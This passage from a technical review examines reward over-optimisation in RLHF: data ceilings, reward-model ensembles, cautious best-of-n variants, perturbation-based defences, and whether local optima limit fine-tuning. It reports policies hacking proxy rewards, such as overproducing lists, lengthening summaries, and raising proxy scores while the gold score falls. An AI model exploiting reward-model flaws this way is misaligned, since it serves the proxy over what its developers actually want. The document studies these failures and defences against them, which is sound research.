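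The data give another ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and any answer outside the data still has an expected reward of μ. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the lead over μ of the best relevant answer in the data (or zero if none beats μ). On average, at most 2pM relevant answers appear in the data. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · (reward − μ)) over those answers, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(t · average of Z) is no larger than the average of exp(tZ). Taking logarithms gives

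average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t makes this σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both ceilings apply at once:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

If D is large enough not to matter, the ceilings are:

| Comparisons M | Ceiling if every answer is relevant (p = 1) | Ceiling if 1% are relevant (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 2.26σ |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 3.26σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 4.17σ |
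| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 4.45σ |

At p = 1, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 21%.

Aouad and colleagues describe a policy whose gain is within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when D and M are large. It picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, so 10,000 comparisons give the full ranking of 141 answers. The same factor holds if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and are sometimes wrong, because the errors average out over many comparisons per answer.

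### The formula in practice

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from a set of 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy.

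A curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. With noise added by changing a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies. Re-weighting the samples by the exponential of their proxy score gave fits similar to those for best-of-n. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

The exact shape is less certain. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), and slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart over this range because, if they match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between those points.

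The good fit also doesn't confirm the explanation. The experiment compared each answer only once, in separate pairs. If rewards were independent, the winner of a pair would beat the mean by only 0.56σ in expectation, however many pairs there were. The expected gain on answers to new prompts, which appear in no comparison, would be zero. The measured gains must therefore come from the proxy applying what it learned from some answers to others, which Aouad and colleagues represent only loosely, through p.

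### Independent rewards as a fully random landscape

Independent rewards, as in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, correspond to the NK model at K = N − 1. The data ceiling can fail at lower K. For example, with 100 sites, K = 0 and normally distributed contributions, a developer can find the better state at each site by comparing two strings that differ only there. After 100 comparisons the developer knows the best of about 10^30 strings, which lies on average 5.6σ above the mean, while the formula would allow only 3.3σ. The KL ceiling still holds, because its proof uses only the distribution of rewards under the reference policy.

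As D grows, the ceiling in the formula rises and then levels off at a limit set by the data, so the formula does not predict over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting D near ln(pM), because a smaller budget forgoes possible improvement and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Their theorem supports the first reason but not the second. The proxy in their proof is each answer's expected true reward given the data, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and optimising the proxy harder never does harm on average. True reward can fall only if the proxy has systematic errors, as trained networks usually do.

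In practice, the recommendation is more useful for deciding how the budget should grow with the number of comparisons than for setting its size, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. With p = 1, the suggested budget is 9.2 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 13.8 for a million.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also try to reduce the proxy's errors by training several reward models and combining their scores. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine them: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic because they lower an answer's score when the models disagree.

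An invented example shows what the rules can and cannot catch. The variance rule here uses a multiple of 0.5, which worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments:

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| fools one member | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 4.5 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
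| fools every member | 0.2 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The answer that one ensemble member overrates scores higher than the sound answer under the mean, but lower under both pessimistic rules. The answer that every member overrates scores highest under all three rules.

Coste and colleagues trained the five reward models in each ensemble on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. With 25% of the labels wrong, the improvement was about 75%. Neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation in best-of-n, but averaging the models' scores did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced the fall in gold score but also needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. That penalty was one-twentieth of what a single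 reward model required, and it reduced performance by almost nothing.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula,

−β · ln(average of exp(−score/β)),

where β sets the degree of pessimism. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. This helps explain when the variance rule goes wrong. For the answer that fools one member, the exact formula at β = 1 gives 0.72, but the variance rule gives 0.02, which is below every member's score. Variance is also hard to estimate from a few members, with a typical error of about 71% for five.

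### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and built five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run.

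The 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on familiar data but often disagreed about the outputs that search found. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more, so combining them corrected fewer errors. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, a separate reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases when a single model made the choice. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from several. The better ensemble requires pretraining five language models, which most developers can't afford.

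Taking the lowest score also requires the members' scores to be comparable, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so one member's low score may mean only that its zero point differs. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that kept the scores near zero. Even so, taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other rules for combining scores, and the plain mean was usually among the best.

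Some faults persisted in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, about 50% of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training a summarization model for quality doubled the length of its summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter, with fewer numerical details. All five ensemble members scored the changed outputs higher. Fahlberg and colleagues' ensembles of protein networks probably failed far from their training data for the same reason.

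Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how shared errors limit the benefit. If J members have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error, relative to a single member's, is

1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J.

| Members J | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

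They also prove that, for light-tailed errors of variance v, best-of-n overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v · ln n) on average, apart from any error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. Reducing the variance therefore allows more search under the same bound. At ρ = 0.5, an ensemble of five members can rank about 2,150 samples with the same guarantee that a single reward model has for 100. Adding more members cannot raise that above 10,000. If the errors were independent, five members would allow 10 billion.

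Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal errors they all share. Suppose every member gives confident answers an extra point. Those answers may really be a point better, or every member may overrate them by a point. The scores are the same either way, so only an outside measurement can tell which is true. But Afrin and Shihab show that an outside judge's own mistakes look exactly like errors shared by the ensemble. Using two outside judges with independent mistakes makes it possible to distinguish judge errors from ensemble errors, but a second language model is unlikely to be independent enough.

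### Coverage and the right number of samples

A single reward model can support more search if the search rule accounts for the model's errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-n in terms of coverage, which is how readily the reference policy produces the answers of a better policy. The coverage coefficient C is the better policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference policy's, averaged over the better policy's answers. C is larger when good answers are harder to find. For example, if the reference policy gets 1% of its answers right, and the better policy gives only those correct answers in the same proportions, then C is 100.

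Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error on the reference policy's answers. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any answer by at most n, so the average squared error on its chosen answers is at most nε² and the average error at most ε√n. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, Huang and colleagues' limit on how far best-of-n falls short of the better policy is

C/n + ε√n.

The first term is the risk of not finding a good answer and the second is the risk of choosing a bad one by mistake. With rewards between 0 and 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit changes with n as follows:

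| Samples n | C/n | ε√n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are worst-case figures, and real reward models may do better. But Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows roughly as ε√n for some combinations of policy, proxy and true reward. An error of 0.01 is small on average, but it allows one answer in 10,000 to be worthless and still receive a perfect score, and a search through 10,000 samples will probably find such an answer.

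Their alternative separates the number of samples from the strength of the search. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · max{0, r(y) − λ},

where λ is a threshold that depends on a chosen degree of caution. The ordinary KL penalty weights answers by the exponential of their score, whereas here the weight grows only in a straight line. No answer's probability can therefore rise beyond a fixed multiple, even with unlimited samples. The guarantee no longer gets worse as n grows, and with the right degree of caution it is the best that any method can achieve, up to a constant.

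The measured benefit of the cautious rule depends on the reward model. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Phi-3-Mini as the policy and 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest reward model, OASST, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. The theory also depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is already optimal, up to constant factors, when success is measured by how often its answer beats a rival's instead of by average reward.

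In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider Huang and colleagues' rule too conservative because it treats all rare answers alike. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the prediction is poor, so an unfamiliar answer needs a higher score to be chosen. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

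Their results, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and OASST as the reward model, were:

| Task | Rule | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | reward model and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| BigBench-Hard | reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | reward model and penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
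| BigBench-Hard | penalty only | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helps, but most of the benefit on GSM8K comes from choosing typical answers, since the penalty alone does nearly as well as the penalty and reward model combined. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the combination still loses 7.5 points as n grows, and the penalty alone does better. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K answers, so its success on other tasks is encouraging, but selecting for typical answers would also exclude an unusual answer that was better.

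### A comparison in reinforcement learning

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several defences under the same conditions. They trained policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters on summarisation and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Their training algorithm scores several answers to each prompt, then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

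Their own method asks how easily that decision could be wrong. A reward model's last layer turns a list of features into a score. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to that layer that would move the score to the other side of the average:

Δ = |score − group average| / (distance of the answer's features from the group's average features).

The method multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is now the size of change the developer wants to guard against. With ε = 0.2, an answer keeps 90% of its effect if Δ = 2 and none if Δ = 0.2. If Δ is below 0.2, the effect reverses. The calculation needs only one reward model and takes almost no extra time.

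A gold model compared the trained policies' answers with human-written ones. The ensemble had three members and used the variance rule:

| Task and policy | Before training | Plain training | Ensemble | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
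| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

Plain training made both policies worse on general instructions. The ensemble limited that damage but did worse than plain training on all four summarisation tests, in contrast to Coste and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Ono and colleagues used smaller reward models in the ensemble to keep its total size comparable. But larger reward models did not help the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy either. Several ensemble results also come from a single run.

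Their method beat every other defence they tested in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Qwen 1.5B on summaries, where a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. They tuned every method using the gold model, so a developer without one might see smaller gains. Their method also relies on the reward model's features, so it can miss errors that the reward model makes with confidence. With a very weak KL penalty of 0.001, the gold score still collapsed.

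With the usual penalty, plain training of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy reached its highest gold score at a KL divergence of about 100 nats from the starting policy. Ono and colleagues' datasets had 116,000 to 2.3 million comparisons, so ln M was only 12 to 15 nats. A developer who used ln M as the KL budget would have stopped reinforcement learning much too early. Aouad and colleagues tested their rule only on best-of-n and re-weighted samples, which use far less KL than reinforcement learning for the same improvement.

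The number of comparisons, M, can also be misleading. Ono and colleagues' method helped most with 116,000 comparisons, one for each prompt, and its advantage shrank as they added more. Beyond about a million, the reward model overfitted and the results of both methods got worse. Aouad and colleagues found steady improvement up to 300,000 comparisons, but they increased M by adding new prompts. Further comparisons on the same prompts probably improve a reward model less on unfamiliar ones, so a budget based on M alone would allow too much search.

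## Whether local peaks stop reinforcement fine-tuning

An uphill walker on an NK landscape stops at the first local peak it reaches, even if it is climbing a faulty proxy. Fine-tuning can get past peaks that would stop a walker, because it changes the probabilities of many answers at once. Local peaks may therefore not limit how far a language model can exploit a reward model's errors, although *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) points out that developers routinely describe stalled runs as "trapped in a local optimum".

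### Tokens as sites

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The NK model's terms carry over to fine-tuning with varying success:

| NK model | Fine-tuning | Match |
|---|---|---|
| site | position in the answer | good, though answers vary in length |
| state of a site | token at that position | good, with tens of thousands of states instead of two |
| string | whole answer | good |
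| fitness | reward model's score | good for a single prompt |
| K | number of other tokens that affect a token's contribution | loose, because the score is not a sum of separate contributions |
| walker | policy | poor, because a walker occupies one string and a policy covers many |
| step | update of the network's weights | poor, because one update changes the probability of many answers |

If an answer has 200 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, each token has 49,999 possible replacements, so the answer has 200 × 49,999 = 9,999,800 neighbours that differ from it by one token. If scores were independent, as on a fully random landscape, the answer would have about a one in ten million chance of scoring higher than all its neighbours.

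If scores were independent and each answer had 10,000,000 neighbours, about 10^933 of the 10^940 possible answers would still be local peaks. A walker that accepted random improvements would stop after about ln(10,000,000), or 16, steps. Having so many neighbours makes the peaks higher, at about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean compared with 2.5 for a binary string of 100 sites. Changing one word often barely affects an answer's quality, so real scores are not independent and real peaks are probably rarer.

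### Moving probability without crossing a valley

In the three-site landscape worked by hand earlier, the local peaks were 000, with a fitness of 0.600, and 111, with 0.867. A walker at 000 can reach 111 only by first dropping to 0.433 or lower. A policy that always answers 000 can move 10% of its probability to 111 without producing the strings in between, which raises its average reward from 0.600 to 0.627.

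This works on every landscape because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities:

J(π) = sum over answers y of π(y) · r(y).

If a policy moves a share t of its probability on every answer to the highest-scoring answer, its expected reward changes from J(π) to (1 − t) · J(π) + t · r_max. This rises steadily with t unless the policy already produces only top-scoring answers. Therefore, no policy can be a local peak below the maximum expected reward, however rugged the scores are.

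A KL penalty doesn't create inferior peaks either. KL divergence is a strictly convex function of the policy, so subtracting it from a linear function leaves an objective with a single peak. *Learning When to Think* (2026) finds this peak by setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

r(y) − β · [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

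Solving for π(y) gives the re-weighted reference policy mentioned in the first section,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique by rewriting the whole objective as

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses the same identity to interpret fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior.

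Suppose the reference policy gives the answer 000 with probability 99% and 111 with probability 1%. Under the optimal policy, the probability of 111 is 12.7% at β = 0.1, 67.7% at β = 0.05 and 99.98% at β = 0.02. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy would stay at zero, but language models rarely assign an answer a probability of exactly zero.

### Why training can still stall

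Training cannot set the probabilities directly. In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable number, or logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. The gradient of the expected reward for answer y's logit is then

π(y) · [r(y) − J(π)].

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that training with exact gradients reaches the best policy even though expected reward is not a concave function of the logits. After t updates, the remaining gap in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

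Training can take a very long time, though, because the gradient for a rare answer is tiny. If a policy answers 000 99.9% of the time and 111 the other 0.1%, the gradient for 111 is 0.00027. If both answers are equally likely, the gradient is 0.067, about 250 times as large. The 2023 survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* describes decision problems in which training takes exponentially long to make much progress.

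Reinforcement fine-tuning can even make a good answer less likely at first. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study a policy with one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and many bad ones in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Suppose their rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 89.9%. The average reward is about −0.82, so the logit gradient is 0.001 × 1.82 ≈ 0.002 for the excellent answer and 0.1 × 1.62 ≈ 0.16 for the mediocre one. Both logits rise, but the mediocre answer's rises about 90 times as fast, so the excellent answer loses probability.

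Shang and colleagues prove that training can stay near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the model's initial probability of giving the excellent one is low enough. Moving probability to the excellent answer would raise the reward immediately, so the mediocre answer is not a local peak, but a developer with a limited budget might not be able to tell it from one. A proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would speed up training.

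They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model, giving half the reward for following either could lead it to learn only that one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that earn a small reward for a safe fallback answer. Once a model almost always gives the fallback answer, the gradient towards solving the task nearly vanishes.

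Sampling is another obstacle. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO has difficulty when every answer in a group earns the same reward. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so the policy learns nothing from them.

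Changing the update rule can help. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give more weight to surprising answers that score above average and less to those that score below average. They prove that, for a single choice among separate options, the limiting form of their method escapes a nearly deterministic bad policy in a time that grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio.

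### Reward variance and stalled training

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to real networks. It proved that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of the policy's rewards on that prompt. The constant depends on the network and the length of the answer. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, this bound falls by a factor of 100, whether the average reward is high or low.

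They looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied. On one of these, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the models often continued the text instead of answering. During reinforcement learning, rewards changed more on prompts where they had varied more (a correlation of 0.48). The correlation was only 0.05 in supervised training on example answers.

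To rule out the possibility that low variation simply means the policy rarely samples good answers, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few labels that they could calculate gradients exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label. When the rewarded label was not among those several, reinforcement learning made very slow progress even with exact gradients, while networks learned it quickly with supervised training.

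Supervised training also worked as a remedy on NarrativeQA:

| Training | Reward on test questions |
|---|---|
| reinforcement learning only | 0.116 |
| best result with a higher learning rate | 0.048 |
| best result with more random sampling | 0.118 |
| best result with a bonus for varied output | 0.113 |
| supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 0.544 |

Cutting the supervised phase to 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps still gave 96% of the full phase's final reward on training questions.

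The reward model affects variance too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that as the proxy's variance shrinks, the time needed to raise either the proxy or the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of that variance. Training can therefore be slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if it gives likely answers nearly equal scores.

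To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with several reward models. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, defined the true reward and labelled the training comparisons. The proxies differed in how many of their training prompts used the policy's own answers instead of answers from an existing dataset. Razin and colleagues also made a perfectly accurate but flat proxy by shrinking the differences between true rewards without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing variances:

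| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| proxy, 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| proxy, 50% policy's own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| proxy, 0% policy's own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| perfectly accurate, flat proxy | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

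The flat proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28 with the gain in true reward. That correlation is negative partly because the experiment included a proxy built to be accurate but flat.

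High variance alone was not enough either. In another experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

### Peaks and saddles in the network's weights

A real network doesn't have a separate logit for each answer. Changing one weight affects many answers at once, and this can create genuine local peaks. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number θ and three possible answers, A, B and C, with logits −θ, 0 and θ and rewards 0.6, 0 and 1:

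| θ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.573 |
| −2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.536 |
| −1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.489 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.533 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 0.876 |

Training that starts at θ = −2 moves left, towards a reward of 0.6, because moving right at first makes the worthless answer B more likely without raising C's probability enough to compensate. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that when a policy with shared features learns from previously recorded actions, the number of local peaks can grow exponentially with the number of available actions. But shared features don't always cause traps. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives an example in which the policy class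 cannot represent the rewards accurately but training still finds the best action.

In networks with many weights, saddle points may be a bigger obstacle than local optima. At a saddle, the gradient is zero, but some directions lead up and others lead down. If each of 100 directions were independently equally likely to lead up or down, the chance that all led down, as at a local peak, would be about 10^−30. The directions in a real network are not independent, so this is only a rough intuition. Dauphin (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that the flat regions around saddles slow training and can make saddles look like local optima.

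Recent experiments also suggest that large language models are usually not on local peaks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on reasoning tasks. The small models seemed to be on local peaks, since almost all changes made them worse. Many changes improved the larger models, though most of these improved one task and made others worse. Trying thousands of random changes and having the best 50 models vote on answers often matched standard reinforcement learning.

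Some of these improvements come from selection and voting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random changes at several noise levels, then retested the best 20 on new mathematics questions. Averaged over 18 models, only a fifth of the 20 were still improvements. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and added random biases to the model's output. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights.

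A model may not be at a local peak even if every altered copy tested does worse. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models by evolution strategies. This method tests 30 randomly altered copies of a model, then moves the model's weights in the average direction of the 30 changes, weighted by how well each copy did. For much of the training, all 30 copies did worse than the model they were made from, yet the model kept improving.

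The copies scored lower because they were too far from the original. Suppose the best direction gains 1 point from the slope but loses 5 from curvature. A step one-tenth as long gains 0.1 but loses only 0.05, because the loss from curvature shrinks with the square of the distance. All the copies were about equally far from the original and lost similar amounts, so their relative scores still indicated which directions led up. An NK walker would have rejected all 30 and stopped.

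Rubin and Ringel studied a task closer to the NK model. A policy reads a sequence of symbols, combines them one at a time using a fixed multiplication table, and earns a reward only if its last token is correct. Their simplest policies are lookup tables, in which each entry gives the next token for one combination of position, current symbol and previous token. Each entry acts like a site, and the expected reward like fitness. They proved that if the symbols are independent and each position has its own table, a search that changes one entry at a time can always reach a perfect score without ever lowering the reward.

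In their simulations, such a search succeeded in all 268 runs, including some on more complicated tables. It accepted changes that left the reward the same, so it could drift until it found an improvement. An idealised form of reinforcement learning solved the easiest task every time but succeeded in only 40 of 168 runs on the others. Local peaks cannot explain those failures, because the landscape had none. Resetting 2% of the entries at random every ten rounds raised reinforcement learning's success on one task from 23 of 60 runs to all 60.

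Genuine traps appeared when every position had to use the same table, or when neighbouring symbols tended to be alike. A language model also uses the same weights at every position, but a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) could imitate the separate tables and follow the uphill route between them with almost no loss. These networks started untrained and learned the task only with a much stronger incentive for varied output than developers normally use, so the results may not apply to pretrained models.

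*Helix* (2026) argues the opposite, that GRPO is prone to local optima. Its proof assumes a landscape with two peaks and a policy that moves as a single point, starting nearer the lower peak. Treating the policy as a single point makes it behave like a walker and leaves out its ability to move probability directly between distant answers.

### Do local peaks limit over-optimisation?

Take the three-site example where the proxy's errors grew along the route, with the altered proxy that traps a walker at 100. The proxy scores of 000, 100, 110 and 111 are 0.50, 0.65, 0.64 and 0.80, and the true values are 0.60, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. Now let a policy optimise the same proxy, starting with 97% on 000 and 1% on each of the others:

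| Penalty β | Probability of 111 | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The peak that stops the walker does not keep the optimal policy away from the worst of the four answers. When the penalty is weak, the policy puts nearly all its probability on that answer.

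Trapping is not a reliable brake for walkers either. Suppose a walker starts at a good string with N = 96 and climbs a proxy that is unrelated to true fitness. Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations give the average number of steps before it stops, and the reversion formula from the mathematics section gives the share of the start's advantage that survives. If each step changes a different site, the results are:

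| K of the proxy | Steps before stopping | Advantage left if the truth has the same K | Advantage left if the truth has K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 13% | 13% |
| 8 | 35 | 1% | 25% |
| 48 | 9 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 95 | 5 | 0% | 85% |

A more rugged proxy stops the walker sooner, but if the true objective is equally rugged, each step also does more damage. Local peaks protect the walker only when the proxy is much more rugged than the true objective. That is probably not the case for reward models, because some of their best-known errors, such as a preference for longer answers, are smooth. Even a walker that changed one token at a time could follow such an error a long way.

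Measurements of over-optimisation also show little sign of trapping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score was still rising while the gold score fell, so the policy was not stuck. Razin and colleagues' 2025 experiments fit this pattern. When they trained on a proxy for long enough, the true reward levelled off earlier than when they trained on the true reward itself, and it sometimes fell.

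The low probability of unusual answers can slow fine-tuning's exploitation of proxy errors, but it is a weaker barrier than a local peak. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy is wrong only about answers that the initial policy almost never gives, training on the proxy and training on the truth produce nearly the same policy for a limited time. For the guarantee to cover longer training, the initial probability of those answers must be exponentially smaller. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors about common features such as length, which a policy can exploit from the first update.

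Low reward variance also slows training, but it slows real improvement as well as exploitation of the proxy. The choice of search method may matter more. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the researchers added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the models' behaviour reasonable. Evolution strategies also performed well on the tasks, so getting stuck early is unlikely to explain the reasonable behaviour.

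## When the reward model changes during training

Most of the proxies so far stayed fixed during the search. In practice, developers often retrain or replace a reward model partway through training. The guarantee that an uphill walk never loses fitness then no longer applies, because it holds only on a fixed landscape. *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos* (Kauffman and Johnsen, 1991) extended the NK model to changing landscapes by letting several species evolve together. In this model, a species' fitness can fall even if no species ever takes a step that lowers its own fitness.

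### Species that reshape one another's landscapes

The extended model, usually called NKC or NKCS, has S species, each a string of N traits. A trait's contribution to fitness depends on its own state, on K other traits in the same species, and on C traits in each species that its own species interacts with. With one partner, every trait therefore has a table of 2^(K + 1 + C) random numbers. The species take turns trying one random change, and a species keeps its change if that raises its own fitness with the other species held fixed. In Kauffman and Johnsen's example, a frog evolves a sticky tongue, which lowers the fly's fitness and makes slippery feet useful to the fly.

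Two species with one trait each (K = 0, C = 1) are enough for a fall. Suppose both have this table:

| Own state, partner's state | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.7 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9 |
| 1, 1 | 0.3 |

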